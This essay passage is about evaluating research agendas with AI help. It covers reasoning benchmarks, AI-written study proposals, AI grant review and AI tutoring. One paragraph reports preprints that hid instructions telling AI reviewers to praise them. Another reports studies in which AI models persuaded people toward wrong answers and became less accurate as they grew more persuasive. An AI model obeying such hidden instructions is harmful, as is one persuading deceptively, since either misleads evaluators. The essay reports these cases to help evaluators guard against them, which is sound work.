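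*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle questions that only argument can settle. Most of the score comes from rating 1,461 objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and the ratings used as the reference are largely one researcher's. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. In November, METR gave newer models similar work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations the models designed to be useful.

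A fifth of the index measures consistency, which doesn't require an answer key. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Evaluators can run this test themselves by asking separate copies of an AI adviser how likely it is that a method will work, and how likely it is that the method will work and companies will adopt it. If the second answer is higher, the adviser's numbers deserve little trust, though an adviser that passes the test may still be wrong.

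Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same divide between methods and questions in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics and compared these with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar. AI models and PhD candidates graded them without knowing which was which. Proposals from almost all the leading models released in 2026 scored higher than Snyder's papers on how convincingly the study would answer its question, but most did not score higher on how much the question mattered. The human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions, so it is unclear whether the models lack an ability that people have or the graders were expressing personal taste.

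### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

Graders who read only a proposal may also misjudge it. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University had more than 100 researchers in language processing write or review research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know the source of each idea, rated ideas from an AI as more novel than those from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the AI or a human expert to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours doing so and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind.

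Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The models were from 2024, and the scores of newer models' ideas may fall less. The warning about reviewers applies whichever model is used, because these reviewers were specialists in the subject and the written ideas still misled them. A funder could pay for a small first stage before comparing agendas, but this would help only if a few months of work can reveal an agenda's faults.

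Funders have begun to use AI to review applications. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tried using language models trained on its past proposals to flag applications that are unlikely to succeed, which people then check. This can save reviewers time on clearly weak applications. But a model trained on past decisions learns the committee's preferences, including any bias against unfamiliar work. Its agreement with the committee is also weak evidence that it can predict results, because human scores predict them poorly. Since 2023, the NIH has barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications because doing so breaches confidentiality.

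Applicants can also tailor their proposals to an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 computer science preprints contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A funder can search for hidden text, but it's much harder to detect that an applicant has refined a proposal by testing it on the same model that will review it.

### An AI that teaches the evaluator

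An evaluator can ask an AI to teach the missing background instead of asking it for a verdict. The AI can find out which steps of an argument the evaluator already accepts, explain the others in order, and test the evaluator's understanding of each before going on. For the evaluator who was 12 steps short, this might raise the chance of grasping each step from 0.9 to 0.99, which would raise the chance of following the whole argument from 0.28 to 0.89, though the lessons would still take many hours. The AI can also describe how experts weigh considerations, but the evaluator lacks the experience to tell whether the description is right.

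Tutoring also removes a useful signal, the evaluator's confusion. Suppose evaluators working alone accept a true step 90% of the time but a false one only 40% of the time, because false steps often confuse them. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the step is true by 2.25. If a fluent tutor clears up the confusion in both cases, so that they accept 99% of true steps and 90% of false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The evaluator follows more of the argument but has less reason to believe it. Someone who couldn't find the flaw in the original argument may be no more able to find it in the tutor's lesson.

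Experiments on persuasion give reason to worry about this. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while either a paid human or an AI tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The AI was more persuasive in both directions, so it helped people more when it was truthful and harmed them more when it was deceptive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A lesson on an unfamiliar subject is also full of factual claims that the learner can't check.

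These models were told to persuade, whereas a tutor would be told to explain. An evaluator can make that difference more reliable by asking for the background before naming the agenda, so that the tutor has no indication of which conclusion to favour. The evaluator can also check textbook material against other sources. For the disputed steps, the evaluator can have one model teach the case for the agenda and another the case against. Using models from different developers helps, though they are trained on much the same text and may share its mistakes.

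Nguyen's way of recognising an adviser is to test them on a subject one knows and extend some trust to the rest. This is riskier with an AI. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long practical tasks, but Baig and colleagues found them close to chance at choosing between safety proposals. A programme officer who finds a model excellent at statistics has therefore learnt little about how well it judges research agendas. The officer could learn more by having the model teach them a few old arguments from the agenda's field, some of which later proved wrong, and counting how often they, as the student, spot the bad ones.
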